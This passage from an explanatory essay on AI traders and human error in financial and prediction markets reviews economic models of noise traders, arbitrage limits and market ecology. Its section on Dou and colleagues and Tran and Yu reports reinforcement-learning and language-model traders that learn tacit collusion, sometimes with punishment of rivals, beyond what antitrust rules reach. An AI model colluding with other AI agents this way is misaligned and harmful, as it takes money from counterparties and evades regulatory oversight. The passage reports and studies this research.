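- "Information-insensitive" investors bought when the price was below the asset's usual value and sold when it was above, ignoring any news about that particular asset. Dou and colleagues compare them to retail traders who follow price charts, or to pension funds hedging a risk.
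- A market maker set the price, trying to keep its own holdings small and its pricing errors low.

The two programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of how much every possible order was worth in every situation, where a situation consisted of the last period's price and value and the current value. After each trade, the program updated one entry:

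new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

At first the programs chose orders at random, but over time they more often chose the order with the highest estimate. Neither program was given the information that it had a rival. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each market and ended each one only after both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods.

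The programs ended up trading less than competitors would and earning more. In a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, their profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or about 10% higher than under competition.

In that market, the last price let each program respond to its rival's trading, even though it had no information that a rival existed. If the price had moved only moderately towards the true value, both programs had held back, and they did so again. If it had moved a lot, both traded aggressively for the next period or two, and both lost money by doing so. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more for a single period, it made an extra profit, but both programs lost money in the next. When they removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

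The check works only if prices reveal what the rival did. When there is a lot of noise, a large price move could come from random orders instead of the rival's. The check also needs many information-insensitive investors to absorb the informed traders' orders. When there are few, the market maker sets prices mainly based on what it infers from orders, so informed traders have to hide their trades among the noise, and the price again reveals little about what each one did.

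**Biased learning.** The programs also held back in markets where the check failed, because bad luck biased their estimates. A large order loses a lot of money when noise traders happen to buy at the same time. After such a loss, the program's estimate for that order drops sharply, so the program stops choosing it and the estimate stays too low. After a lucky large order, the program keeps choosing it, and its estimate soon falls to a realistic level. Over time, the programs abandon large orders that would have been profitable on average. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more in these markets, it made money and its rival did not react. They call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and use "artificial intelligence" for collusion sustained by price triggers.

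The programs' profits did not always come from noise traders. In the low-noise market, the two programs each made about 54 units a period on average. Information-insensitive investors lost the whole 108, while noise traders roughly broke even. With a thousand times as much noise, information-insensitive investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20. With still more noise, noise traders lost 125 and information-insensitive investors gained 16. When there were few information-insensitive investors, the profits came almost entirely from noise traders.

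Most of these losses would have happened without collusion. In the low-noise market, the 10% increase from collusion accounts for only about 5 of the 54 units that each program earned. Similarly, two traders in Kyle's market who act as one make $1,000 together instead of $943. Nine traders acting as one would make $1,000 instead of $600, so collusion costs noise traders most when there are many traders who could collude. But collusion is also harder to sustain among many traders. It weakened as Dou and colleagues raised the number of programs from two to nine, though in the low-noise market this began only at four programs.

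### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to Dou and colleagues' use of "collusion", counting 322 uses of the word and its variants in their 44-page paper. Brown argues that collusion means a secret agreement with a hint of wrongdoing, while Dou and colleagues state in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent.

Brown has a point about the word "collusion". Large traders ordinarily hold back to avoid moving the price against themselves, and the lone trader in Kyle's model does so with no one to collude with. But Dou and colleagues measure profits against a competitive benchmark that already includes this kind of restraint. They define collusion as traders earning more than competitors would when each could make a quick gain at the others' expense by trading more. Whatever the behaviour is called, the extra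 profit comes from whoever is on the other side of the trades. Dou and colleagues also note that US antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so it might not reach programs that have neither.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, separate the two mechanisms by arguing that a cartel exists only if its members punish cheats. They tested for punishment by copying a simulated market in mid-run, forcing one trader in the copy to cheat for one period, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions. In their Kyle market, Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading. Cheating earned an extra 23% of a period's competitive profit, yet the rival never reacted to it. Learners that counted only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by punishment, restricted their trading even more. The bias disappeared when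 the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

This supports Dou and colleagues' account of biased learning, but it is weaker evidence about price triggers, since Tran and Yu's market had no information-insensitive investors. It also suggests competition could remove the extra profit from biased learning, because a firm that corrected the bias in its own program would make more money by trading more aggressively, and its rivals would not retaliate. Profits protected by price triggers should be harder for competition to remove, because a program that trades more aggressively soon loses more than it gained.

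### From simulated learners to real markets

Dou and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, and there are reasons not to read the 10% as a forecast. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach stable behavior. At one trade a second, that is between about eight months and 1,600 years, in a market whose rules never change. Firms could train their programs in a simulator instead, and Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds already do this. But each firm would then be training against its own guess at its rivals' programs, and it is not clear that restraint learned in separate simulators would last once the programs traded against each other.

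Today's autonomous AI traders are also more likely to be language models than Q-learning tables. Tran and Yu put several language models in the Kyle market with a plain description of it and an instruction to maximise profit. The models earned no more than competitive profits, and none punished a rival unless told to. Some placed orders that looked collusive, but only because they barely adjusted to the amount of noise in the market. One small model, which Tran and Yu trained against copies of itself, learned to set its order size equal to the asset value given in its prompt. In one version of the market, this earned 15% more than competition would, roughly what a cartel would make, but the model traded the same way when it had no rival. Tran and Yu did not test models from every leading developer or agents with tools, so more capable traders might behave differently.

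Language models have held prices up for longer in simulated shops. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sellers run by a language model reached stable collusion after an average of 195 rounds in pairs, 208 in groups of three and 542 in groups of four. Groups of five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. Collusion should be harder in a market, because sellers in a shop can see one another's prices, while traders must infer their rivals' orders from a noisy price.

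The number of programs that can trade against a given mistake may therefore matter more than how clever they are. In an interview for Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein listed conditions that make collusion easier, including AI technology concentrated in a few firms, a monopoly of data, and programs that resemble one another. Heavily traded shares attract many well-funded rivals, but a prediction-market contract on a local election might attract only two AI traders. In Kyle's market, two traders together make 94% of what one would, even if they compete as hard as they can. That profit would last only until a third and fourth trader decided it was worth spending $8 to look.

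## The case that mistaken traders survive and are risky to bet against

Both views so far assume that someone who spots a mistake can safely bet against it. Other economists argue that the bet is often risky, and that mistaken traders can stay in the market for a long time, sometimes earning more than those who bet against them.

The case that mistaken traders survive is a reply to Milton Friedman. In a 1953 essay in favour of floating exchange rates, Friedman addressed the worry that speculators would make currencies swing wildly. He argued that to push a price away from value, speculators on average have to buy when it is high and sell when it is low, so they should lose money and eventually leave the market. If Friedman was right, human error in markets shrinks over time, and AI agents that specialize in exploiting it may find little left.

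### The risk that noise traders create

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, built a model in which this argument can fail. It has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange the safe asset for $1 at any time. The other exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on what people will pay for it. Since its dividends are the same and equally certain, it ought to cost $1 too.

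In this model, people live for two periods. They invest when young, and when old they sell to the next generation and spend the money. Some are careful investors who know the true odds. The rest are noise traders, who all misjudge the asset's next price by the same amount. That amount changes unpredictably from one generation to the next.

A careful investor who sees the asset at 75 cents knows that it is worth $1. But the investor will have to sell it to people who may be gloomier still and pay only 60 cents. This danger is called noise-trader risk, and it exists even though nothing about the asset itself is uncertain. Careful investors therefore buy less than they otherwise would, and the price settles at

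price = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²).

Here μ is the share of investors who are noise traders, and ρ is how far today's noise traders overestimate the next price. This error varies across generations, with mean ρ* and standard deviation σ. The rate r is both the dividend and the interest rate on the safe asset, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk.

Suppose that half of all investors are noise traders, that safe money doubles in a generation (r = 1), and that γ is 25. Noise traders overestimate the next price by 50 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 40 cents. The four terms then work as follows:

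- The 1 is the asset's true value of $1.
- The second term is today's mood. It makes the price vary with a standard deviation of 10 cents.
- The third term is the noise traders' usual optimism, which adds 25 cents.
- The last term is the discount that investors demand for noise-trader risk, which takes off 50 cents.

The asset therefore sells for 75 cents on average, even though careful investors know it is worth $1 and noise traders are optimistic about it.

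### Four effects on the noise traders' returns

De Long and colleagues then asked who earns more. If both kinds of investor start with the same wealth, the noise traders' average return exceeds the careful investors' by

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²) / (2γμσ²).

Each part of the formula corresponds to one effect. The first ρ* is the "hold more" effect: optimists own more of the risky asset, so they collect more of the reward for bearing its risk. The ρ*² is the "price pressure" effect, because their buying raises the price and lowers the return on every share. The σ² in the numerator is the "buy high-sell low" effect, which De Long and colleagues also call the Friedman effect. Noise traders buy most when others of their generation are also buying, and they usually sell to a less optimistic generation. The denominator is the "create space" effect. The more erratic noise traders are, the riskier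 it is to bet against them, so careful investors bet less, which reduces the losses from price pressure and from buying high and selling low.

With the example's numbers, the fraction reduces to ρ*² + σ². The table shows the result, in cents per person per generation, for three levels of average optimism.

| Noise traders' average optimism | Hold more | Price pressure | Buy high, sell low | Noise traders' extra return | Average price |
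|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10 | −1 | −16 | −7 | 55 |
| 50 | +50 | −25 | −16 | +9 | 75 |
| 90 | +90 | −81 | −16 | −7 | 95 |

In the middle row, a noise trader owns 1.5 units of the risky asset on average, and a careful investor owns 0.5. Each unit earns 25 cents more than the safe asset, so the noise trader gains 25 cents from the extra unit and loses 16 cents to bad timing. Noise traders who are only slightly optimistic don't hold enough extra units to make up for their bad timing, and very optimistic ones push the price up until most of the extra return is gone. Noise traders who are pessimistic on average always earn less than careful investors.

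The example needs people to dislike risk intensely. With γ at 25, someone would pay more than 8 cents to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 10 cents. If γ is halved, noise traders earn at least 19 cents less than careful investors at every level of optimism. But this version of the model leaves out the uncertainty in real companies' dividends. If the $1 dividend varies with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the lower γ gives exactly the figures in the table. The result is therefore less fragile than the simplest version suggests, although it still requires noise traders to be moderately optimistic.

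Careful investors also profit. In the middle row they earn 20.5 cents more than they would from the safe asset alone, and noise traders earn 29.5 cents more. De Long and colleagues say this money comes from whoever owned the risky asset when noise traders first appeared, because its price fell then. An AI trader in this market could therefore profit from human error, but only by taking a risk that limits the size of its bets.

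### Higher returns, lower welfare

The noise traders' extra 9 cents do not make them better off, because they hold far more risk than they would choose if they understood it. Under De Long and colleagues' formula, they would need an average of 41 cents each in compensation to be as well off, by their own preferences, as the careful investors.

Whether noise traders die out depends on what newcomers copy. Suppose a few investors in each generation switch to whichever strategy earned more in the last one. In the example without dividend risk, noise traders multiply if they start with more than about two-fifths of the market and dwindle if they start with less. With dividend risk, they never disappear. If newcomers instead copy whichever group was better off after accounting for risk, noise traders dwindle almost to nothing. De Long and colleagues think the first rule is more realistic, since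 people tend to credit a high return to skill. They add that a steady supply of new noise traders would keep the mistake going even if nobody copied it. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, gets a similar result from a simple evolutionary model. In that model, cheaper AI trading reduces the share of mistaken traders but eliminates them only if its cost advantage is large enough.

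### Betting with other people's money

De Long and colleagues give their investors short lives to stand in for real pressures, such as pension funds reviewing their managers every three years. A careful investor who never had to sell could buy the risky asset at 75 cents, collect its dividends forever and ignore its price. Enough investors like that would push the price back to $1. The model's result therefore depends on how long the owner of the money will wait, even if the software managing it could hold a position for decades.

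Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that a small number of specialists do most of the betting against mispricing, using money from outsiders who don't understand the trades. When such a bet loses money, the outsiders cannot tell bad luck from incompetence, so some of them withdraw even though the bet has become more attractive.

Their numerical example is easier to follow in dollars. A company has a million shares worth $1 each, and everyone will know this by the third period. Noise traders are too pessimistic and will spend only $700,000 on the shares. A fund invests its $200,000, so the price is 90 cents and the fund owns about 222,000 shares. In the second period the noise traders become more pessimistic and will spend only $600,000. The price falls, and the fund loses about $30,000. Its clients then withdraw 20 cents for every dollar lost, or about $6,000. To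 pay them, the fund has to sell about 8,000 shares, which leaves the price at 76 cents.

Anyone who could wait for the third period would gain 11% by buying the shares at 90 cents and 31% by buying them at 76 cents, yet the fund was selling at 76. If the fund had still had $200,000 to invest, the price would have been 80 cents. A manager who expects to have to sell at a low price may hold money back from the start. In the example, the fund invests everything as long as the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%. If the chance is 50%, it invests only 87% of its money, and the first price is 87 cents instead of 90.

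Shleifer and Vishny saw something like this in American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. As the shares fell, many funds that specialise in cheap stocks, meaning those with low prices relative to the company's assets or earnings, bought heavily. Prices kept falling, the funds lost most of their clients' money, and they had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had not survived to benefit. Cheap stocks in general pose a milder version of this problem. A portfolio of them had only about a 60% chance of beating the S&P 500 over a single year, though its chances were much better over five, so a manager whose clients judge each year separately has good reason to avoid them.

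They also expected new funds to suffer more than established ones, because clients trust them less. An AI trading fund with a few months' record would be especially exposed.

But AI might also weaken the argument. Shleifer and Vishny considered a market in which millions of small traders each make tiny bets on many mispriced assets, so that none of them would face a squeeze like the fund's. They dismissed the idea because small traders typically lack the knowledge to find such bets, but that objection is less convincing now that a forecast costs $8 than it was in 1997. The small traders would lose their protection from a squeeze if most of them used the same model and made the same bets.

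### Whether the mistaken keep their money

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how risky an asset is and have no effect on prices. In the model, they can earn more than careful investors and will almost certainly come to own a large share of all wealth, even though they take excessive risks and spend more.

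Suppose that stocks return 6 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%. A careful investor with a moderate dislike of risk keeps half of their savings in stocks. Another investor has the same tastes but believes that the variance of stock returns is half what it really is, and so keeps everything in stocks. The second investor's wealth typically grows about 1.5 percentage points a year faster, and after fifty years it is about twice as large. But someone who borrows enough to hold stocks worth three times their savings typically does no better than they would holding cash.

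This investor takes more risk than they realise and earns a return for it. Nobody on the other side of the market makes money from the mistake, so this kind of survivor is a poor source of profit for an AI specialist. The argument doesn't apply to people who trade too often or overpay for long shots, because they take on costs that bring no reward.

The 1991 result also depends on noise traders having no effect on prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, point out that other economists reached the opposite conclusion with a fuller model in which prices respond and people spend some of their wealth over time. Among them were Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (final version 2006) that if people are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, wealth ends up with those whose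 beliefs are closest to the truth. This may not hold if there are events that people cannot bet on.

Accuracy can also be hard to define. In *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev 2012), investors learn about economic growth from a public signal. If they differ only in their beliefs about average growth, the best forecaster comes to dominate the market. But if some rely on the signal too much and others too little, an investor who wrongly thinks the signal is worthless can come to dominate.

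Friedman also assumed that traders who lose their money stop affecting prices. Kogan and colleagues showed that they can still do so. In one example from their model, a single asset makes one payment, in year 400. The expected payment grows by 12% a year, but pessimists believe it shrinks by about 1%. By year 100, careful investors almost certainly own nearly everything. Yet across a wide range of outcomes, the asset's price is about five times as volatile as it would be without the pessimists. The pessimists put their remaining money into bets that pay off if the economy collapses. Money would be most valuable then, so the price of those bets strongly affects the asset's price today. This influence lasts for roughly the first third of the 400 years.

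The example assumes an extreme belief and an extremely long period, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. It also shows that prices can stay wrong even after mistaken traders have lost nearly all their money and have little left for anyone else to win.

### Where an end date removes the protection

Noise-trader risk comes from having to sell at a price that depends on other people's moods. A contract that settles at a known value on a known date removes this risk for anyone who can wait. De Long and colleagues found that if their risky asset had a guaranteed final payout, careful investors in the last period would want to bet without limit against any mispricing.

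Closed-end funds provide evidence that betting against mistaken traders is risky. These funds own a portfolio of stocks and issue a fixed number of shares, which trade on an exchange. Anyone can work out what the portfolio is worth, but the fund's shares have often sold for considerably less, and the gap widens and narrows over time. De Long and colleagues argue that buyers demand this discount because the gap may be wider when they have to sell. Consistent with this, the gap shrinks sharply when a fund announces that it will let investors redeem their shares at the value of the portfolio. They admit that their theory does not explain why investors don't break these funds up as soon as a gap appears.

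Most prediction-market contracts have such an end date, often only days away. Suppose a trader sells the earlier long shot, worth 8 cents, for 10 cents and puts up the other 90 cents in full. If excited buyers push the price to 20 cents the next day, the trader has a loss on paper but never has to buy the contract back. At settlement, the payout depends only on whether the event happened. The trader still bears the risk that it happens, but can spread that risk over many unrelated contracts. The protection is weaker for a contract on an election two years away, because the money is tied up until then and its owner may want it back sooner.

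Frequent settlement also makes mistaken traders lose money faster. Suppose two people start with equal accounts, and each splits their whole account between "Yes" and "No" on a series of such long shots, in proportion to their beliefs. One correctly believes the chance is 8%, and the other believes it is 10%. Whatever prices they trade at, the second person will typically have half as much money as the first after about 290 contracts, which takes about six weeks at fifty contracts a week. Bettors who refill their accounts from their wages can keep going much longer, and newcomers can replace those who quit.

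Shleifer and Vishny noticed a similar pattern among professionals in the 1990s. Hedge funds concentrated on bonds and currencies, where they could estimate value with some confidence and profit quickly, and did much less in stocks. If AI traders follow the same logic, they will compete hardest over errors in short-lived contracts. Mistakes about a company's value may last for years, so betting on their correction will suit only traders whose backers can tolerate losses in the meantime.

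## Ecological models of competing trading strategies

How much AI traders can profit from human error depends on how much money the traders making the errors still have and how much money others are already using to exploit them. Trading changes both amounts, because winners reinvest and attract backers while losers run down their accounts or quit. A strategy that works this year can therefore erode the conditions that made it profitable. Biologists face a similar problem when they ask how many foxes a population of rabbits can feed.

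*Market force, ecology, and evolution* (2002), by the physicist J. Doyne Farmer, compares a market to an ecosystem. It draws on his time at Prediction Company, a trading firm whose computers made every decision. Each trading strategy is like a species, and the money invested in it is like the species' population. Natural selection occurs as investors move money to strategies that have done well. Speculators are like animals because they have to make money from trading to survive. People who trade for other reasons, such as raising cash or reducing risk, are like plants because they bring in money from outside.

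Farmer also listed ways the analogy fails. Nature has no equivalent of a price that everyone can see at once. Traders can combine any two strategies, while species cannot interbreed, and people invent strategies on purpose, which is presumably much faster than random mutation.

### How a strategy limits itself

In Farmer's market, traders place orders and a market maker fills them. The price moves with the net order, which is purchases minus sales:

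new price = old price × e^(net order / L).

L is the market's liquidity. If L is $10 million, net purchases of $100,000 raise the price by about 1%. With this formula, two orders in a row move the price exactly as far as one order of their combined size.

Suppose mistaken buyers will push a price up by 2% tomorrow. A trader who has noticed their habit buys c dollars' worth today and sells tomorrow. If nobody else reacts, the purchase raises today's price by c/L and the sale lowers tomorrow's by the same amount, so the trader's return is about 2% − c/L.

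| Money in the strategy | Return | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.5% | $750 |
| $100,000 | 1.0% | $1,000 |
| $150,000 | 0.5% | $750 |
| $200,000 | 0% | $0 |

Farmer compared the most profitable amount, here $100,000, to a carrying capacity, the population that an environment can support. A trader who stops there leaves half of the predictable rise in place. One who keeps reinvesting ends up with $200,000 in the strategy and no profit, and the whole 2% rise happens a day earlier. Farmer thought that even the best traders struggle to estimate the right amount and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. In this example, investing twice the right amount eliminates the profit.

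### Competitors, predators and partners

Strategies also affect one another's returns. In Farmer's model, a strategy gains from another by taking a position before the other does, and loses by taking the same position at the same time. Two traders with identical strategies therefore always reduce each other's returns. This is true even of trend followers, who buy whatever has been rising and are often thought to benefit from one another's trades. A trader who buys first and then persuades others to buy does benefit, but the others are using a different strategy.

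The signs of these effects define the relationship between any two strategies, A and B.

| More money in A makes B's return | More money in B makes A's return | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| fall | fall | competition |
| fall | rise | A preys on B |
| rise | rise | mutualism (each helps the other) |

Farmer then assumed that each strategy reinvests a fixed fraction of its profits. If this happens slowly, the money in each strategy follows the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe populations of predators and prey:

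growth of c_j = c_j × (g_1j c_1 + g_2j c_2 + …) + μ_j c_j + γ_j.

Here c_j is the money in strategy j, and g_1j is the effect of strategy 1 on strategy j, adjusted for liquidity and the rate of reinvestment. The term μ_j is income from outside the market, such as dividends, and γ_j is money people bring in for reasons unrelated to profit. The equation multiplies the two strategies' money together because a predator's catch depends on both populations, since doubling the number of either foxes or rabbits doubles their encounters.

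Without μ and γ, the traders' capital in the model would eventually fall to zero, because their orders move prices against them and they lose money as a group to the market maker. Farmer concluded that the market has to receive money from outside for anything interesting to happen.

### Illustration: exploiters who live on new money

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Mistaken traders have H million dollars in their accounts and bring in another 100 million a year. Exploiters have E million. Each year, the mistaken traders lose 0.01 × H × E. Exploiters keep half of that, and the rest goes to exchanges, brokers and other traders. The exploiters' running costs are 0.2 × E a year. So

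yearly change in H = 100 − 0.01 × H × E

yearly change in E = 0.005 × H × E − 0.2 × E.

Exploiters' money (E) stops changing when 0.005 × H = 0.2, so H = 40. Mistaken traders' money (H) stops changing when their losses equal the new money they bring in, which requires E = 250 when H = 40. The market settles at these levels from any starting point where both groups have some money.

Suppose AI halves the exploiters' running costs. H falls to 20 and E rises to 500, but the yearly loss is still 100. The loss doubles only if twice as much new money arrives.

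| | Original case | Costs halve | New money doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken traders' money | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Exploiters' money | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| Yearly loss | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Exploiters' yearly share | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average time before a dollar is lost | 21 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |

Cheaper exploitation makes people lose their money sooner, but over the long run they cannot lose more than they bring in. Once the market settles, exploiters spend their whole share on running costs, whatever those costs are. They earn extra for a while after costs fall, about 25 million in the first year, but their growth gradually uses up the advantage. If they grow only by reinvesting profits, half of it is gone within about seven years. An AI trader's lasting income therefore depends less on its skill than on how many new, error-prone customers keep arriving with money.

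The illustration leaves out withdrawals and changes in the inflow, which would alter the numbers. If people took out half of their balance each year, they would lose 80 a year before the fall in costs and 90 afterwards, so cheaper exploitation would increase their losses. The inflow might shrink as people hear about the losses, or grow if platforms advertise more.

A more serious problem is that the illustration assumes more exploiting money always means faster losses. More exploiters can mean smaller losses when they compete on price, as when rival sellers undercut one another on an overpriced long shot. The illustration cannot show this because it has no prices. It also fits stocks poorly, because companies' earnings add to investors' accounts too.

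### Three strategies in one market

Prices do respond to trading in the model of Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, and there the mistaken traders are not simply prey. The simulated market has one stock, one bond and three strategies:

- Value investors estimate what the stock is worth from its past dividends. They buy when the price is below their estimate, often with borrowed money, and sell when it is above.
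- Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. This can pay because changes in the dividend tend to persist slightly, which value investors ignore.
- Noise traders, who represent non-professional investors, trade largely at random but lean slightly towards buying when the stock is cheap. Their errors about its value take about six years to fade by half.

Scholl and colleagues measured how returns depend on the mix of strategies by holding each group's wealth fixed, averaging returns over many long runs, and repeating this for different splits of the total wealth. Each strategy tended to earn the most when it held little of the money. This is called density dependence, meaning that a strategy's return depends on how much money follows it and its rivals. When noise traders had 42% of the wealth, the average returns of value investors and trend followers both fell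 steadily as their own shares grew. Value investors also earned much more when noise traders had more money, while trend followers' returns barely changed.

All three strategies earned the same average return, 2.05% a year, when noise traders held about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. An investor who held the stock would have earned about 2%. Scholl and colleagues loosely call this division of wealth the efficient equilibrium. Noise traders did rather well there, since their returns varied least, with a standard deviation of 4.1% against 4.6% for trend followers and 6.8% for value investors.

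They then measured how a small increase in one group's wealth near this point affects every group's return. The table gives the effect, in basis points, of one extra percentage point of total wealth.

| Effect on the return of | More noise trading | More value investing | More trend following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Value investors | +26.6 | −10.6 | +22.4 |
| Trend followers | +11.1 | +15.2 | −19.3 |

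Each strategy's returns fall as more money goes into it, and trend following's fall the most. But more money in any strategy raises the returns of the other two, which surprised Scholl and colleagues at first. Their explanation is that the market is efficient at this point, so extra money in any strategy makes it less efficient and gives the others something to exploit. For example, more trend following makes prices overshoot, and value investors can profit from the correction. Scholl and colleagues were not sure whether this would also happen with a richer set of strategies.

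In the illustration, giving exploiters more money always hurts the mistaken traders. In this model, noise traders gain slightly from extra value investors, which fits the idea that competition among informed traders can give everyone else better prices. But value investors gain about thirty times as much from extra noise traders.

The relationships between strategies also change with their shares of wealth. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, noise traders 26% and trend followers 19%, more trend following lowers value investors' returns, while more value investing raises trend followers' returns. By the definitions above, trend followers are then predators of value investors.

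Scholl and colleagues also removed one strategy at a time and measured how much the others' returns fell, to find which strategies profit from which. Near the efficient point, noise traders are at the bottom of the food chain, value investors profit from them, and trend followers profit mainly from value investors. This is compatible with the mutual help in the table, because removing a group entirely is a much bigger change than adding a little to it. When trend followers hold 80% of the wealth, the chain becomes a circle in which value investors exploit noise traders, trend followers exploit value investors, and noise traders exploit the price swings that trend followers cause.

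These shifts are so strong that the Lotka-Volterra equations, which assume fixed effects, describe this market poorly. The same criticism applies to the fixed 0.01 in the illustration, but the illustration's long-run limit on losses depends on the inflow of new money, not on that number.

### Why the market rarely settles

When Scholl and colleagues let the groups reinvest their returns, the average path led back to the efficient point from most starting positions. But individual runs wandered widely, and after 200 simulated years the shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from the balanced ones. Some large shifts took over a century.

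The model market is slow to recover its balance because returns are a poor guide to which strategy is better. A common measure of a strategy's quality is the Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Holding the US stock market has an annual ratio of roughly 0.5. Scholl and colleagues calculated that it would take about 400 years to show with reasonable confidence that a strategy with a ratio of 0.6 was better. In the meantime, investors move their money in response to luck as much as skill. Making investors respond faster to returns barely sped up the recovery, and when they responded five times as strongly as in the basic model, one of the three groups almost always went bankrupt.

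Shifts in wealth away from the balance affect prices. In one 200-year simulation, the groups' shares of wealth explained 79% of the variation in the stock's volatility and 33% of the variation in the gap between its price and its value. The stock was most volatile when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were rich.

In his earlier paper, Farmer estimated that markets take less time, years to decades, to remove a profitable pattern. Distinguishing a good strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, from a lucky one takes about four years of returns. A fund that earns 25% a year and grows only by reinvesting its profits needs about thirty years to turn $1 million into $1 billion.

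These waits are long because a year of stock trading reveals little about skill, but contracts that settle quickly reveal much more. In the earlier example of selling 1,000 unrelated long shots, the average weekly gain was more than twice its standard deviation, so one typical week would give reasonable confidence in the strategy. Money could therefore move to good strategies much faster in prediction markets than in stocks, and the profits from any one mistake would probably fade faster too.

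Scholl and colleagues deliberately kept the model simple. It treats each strategy as a single fund, nobody invents new strategies, and they chose some settings so that each strategy would be profitable under some conditions. The best strategy in such a market keeps changing. *Towards Evology* (2022), which fits a related model to American mutual funds, describes the search for the best strategy as deceptive, with no clear answer.

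### Whether mistaken habits persist

Real people also change their strategies. Lo (2004), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, argues that investors adapt simple rules of thumb to a changing environment rather than working out the best possible decision. On this view, learning this way would be expected to produce habits such as overconfidence, overreaction and a strong dislike of losses. If so, even experienced traders can start making mistakes when markets change and their old rules stop working. The arrival of AI traders could be one such change.

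In Zhang's evolutionary model, such habits can last because disciplined and mistaken traders help each other. Whichever type does better grows as a share of the market. In the main example, the two types grow at the rates

disciplined: 1 + (share of mistaken traders) − 0.4

mistaken: 1 + 0.6 × (share of disciplined traders).

In a model of two competing strategies, disciplined traders do better when there are more mistakes to exploit, but they pay 0.4 for research and other costs. Mistaken traders do better when there are more disciplined traders to keep prices sensible and trade with them. The two groups do equally well when 37.5% of traders are disciplined, and the market moves to that mix from any mixed starting point. If AI cut the cost of disciplined trading from 0.4 to zero, the disciplined share would rise to 62.5%, leaving more than a third of traders mistaken.

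Zhang's result depends on a benefit that mistaken traders get from disciplined ones, which Zhang assumes rather than derives. If this benefit were set to zero instead of 0.6, mistaken traders would disappear once disciplined trading cost nothing extra. Simulations by Scholl and colleagues support such a benefit near the efficient point, but only a very small one.

The outcome also reverses if each type mainly makes conditions worse for the other. The 37.5% mix then becomes a tipping point, and disciplined traders take over the whole market if their share starts above it, while mistaken traders take over if it starts below. Zhang suggests that many AI traders with similar data and models could cause such a reversal by crowding into the same trades, as quantitative funds did in August 2007. This is a conjecture, because the model includes neither prices nor a separate group of AI traders.

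### Populations of trading agents

*FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single market with an order book and 20 types of automated trader, including AI traders. Some, such as noise traders and trend followers, follow simple rules. Others are neural networks trained to forecast prices, reinforcement learning programs, or agents that read the news with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024.

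Three forces changed how common each type was. Selection increased the share of types with above-average estimated long-term value. Innovation, which represented imitation and experiment, moved the shares towards a randomly drawn mix. Random shocks then moved the shares up or down. Zou and colleagues ran each set-up 128 times.

Results depended heavily on the circumstances. The market became more diverse after a burst of good news, but a few language-model agents came to dominate after bad news. In a simulation of 7 July 2025 with trading costs of 0.5%, most types of agent lost money, including language-model agents such as FinCon, while two forecasting networks took most of the gains. But over longer simulated periods of rising and falling markets, the language-model agents consistently ranked higher than the others.

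Zou and colleagues also removed selection and innovation one at a time. No type pulled ahead without selection. When innovation was removed, two language-model agents quickly took over, and the average share of the most common type rose from 34% to 53%. Diversity in a market of AI traders may depend on people continuing to try new approaches, because competition alone tends to concentrate money in a few of them.

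The experiment provides little evidence about human error, because no group in it behaves like a real population of mistaken people with new money to lose, and the shares change by rules that Zou and colleagues chose. It provides better evidence about how to test trading agents. Firms usually test them on past prices, which do not react to an agent's orders or to rivals that copy it, but an agent that does well against one set of rivals may not do well against another.

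Testing any of these models on real markets requires data on who traded with whom, and Scholl and colleagues found only a few studies that had it. They compare working without such data to seeing that one animal has eaten another without knowing the species of either. Data on AI traders are even scarcer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, found no study that had measured how closely different agents' positions move together in live markets. Regulators could in principle provide the missing data, since they can see the accounts of everyone in the markets they oversee.

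## Individual losses to algorithms in stock and derivatives markets

Researchers rarely get records that identify every trader in a market. Two studies that used such records, one of Taiwanese shares in the 1990s and one of Indian derivatives in the 2020s, found that individuals as a group lost money year after year. It is harder to tell how much of that money other traders earned by exploiting mistakes, because some went to brokers and taxes and some compensated other traders for taking risk.

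### Every trade in Taiwan

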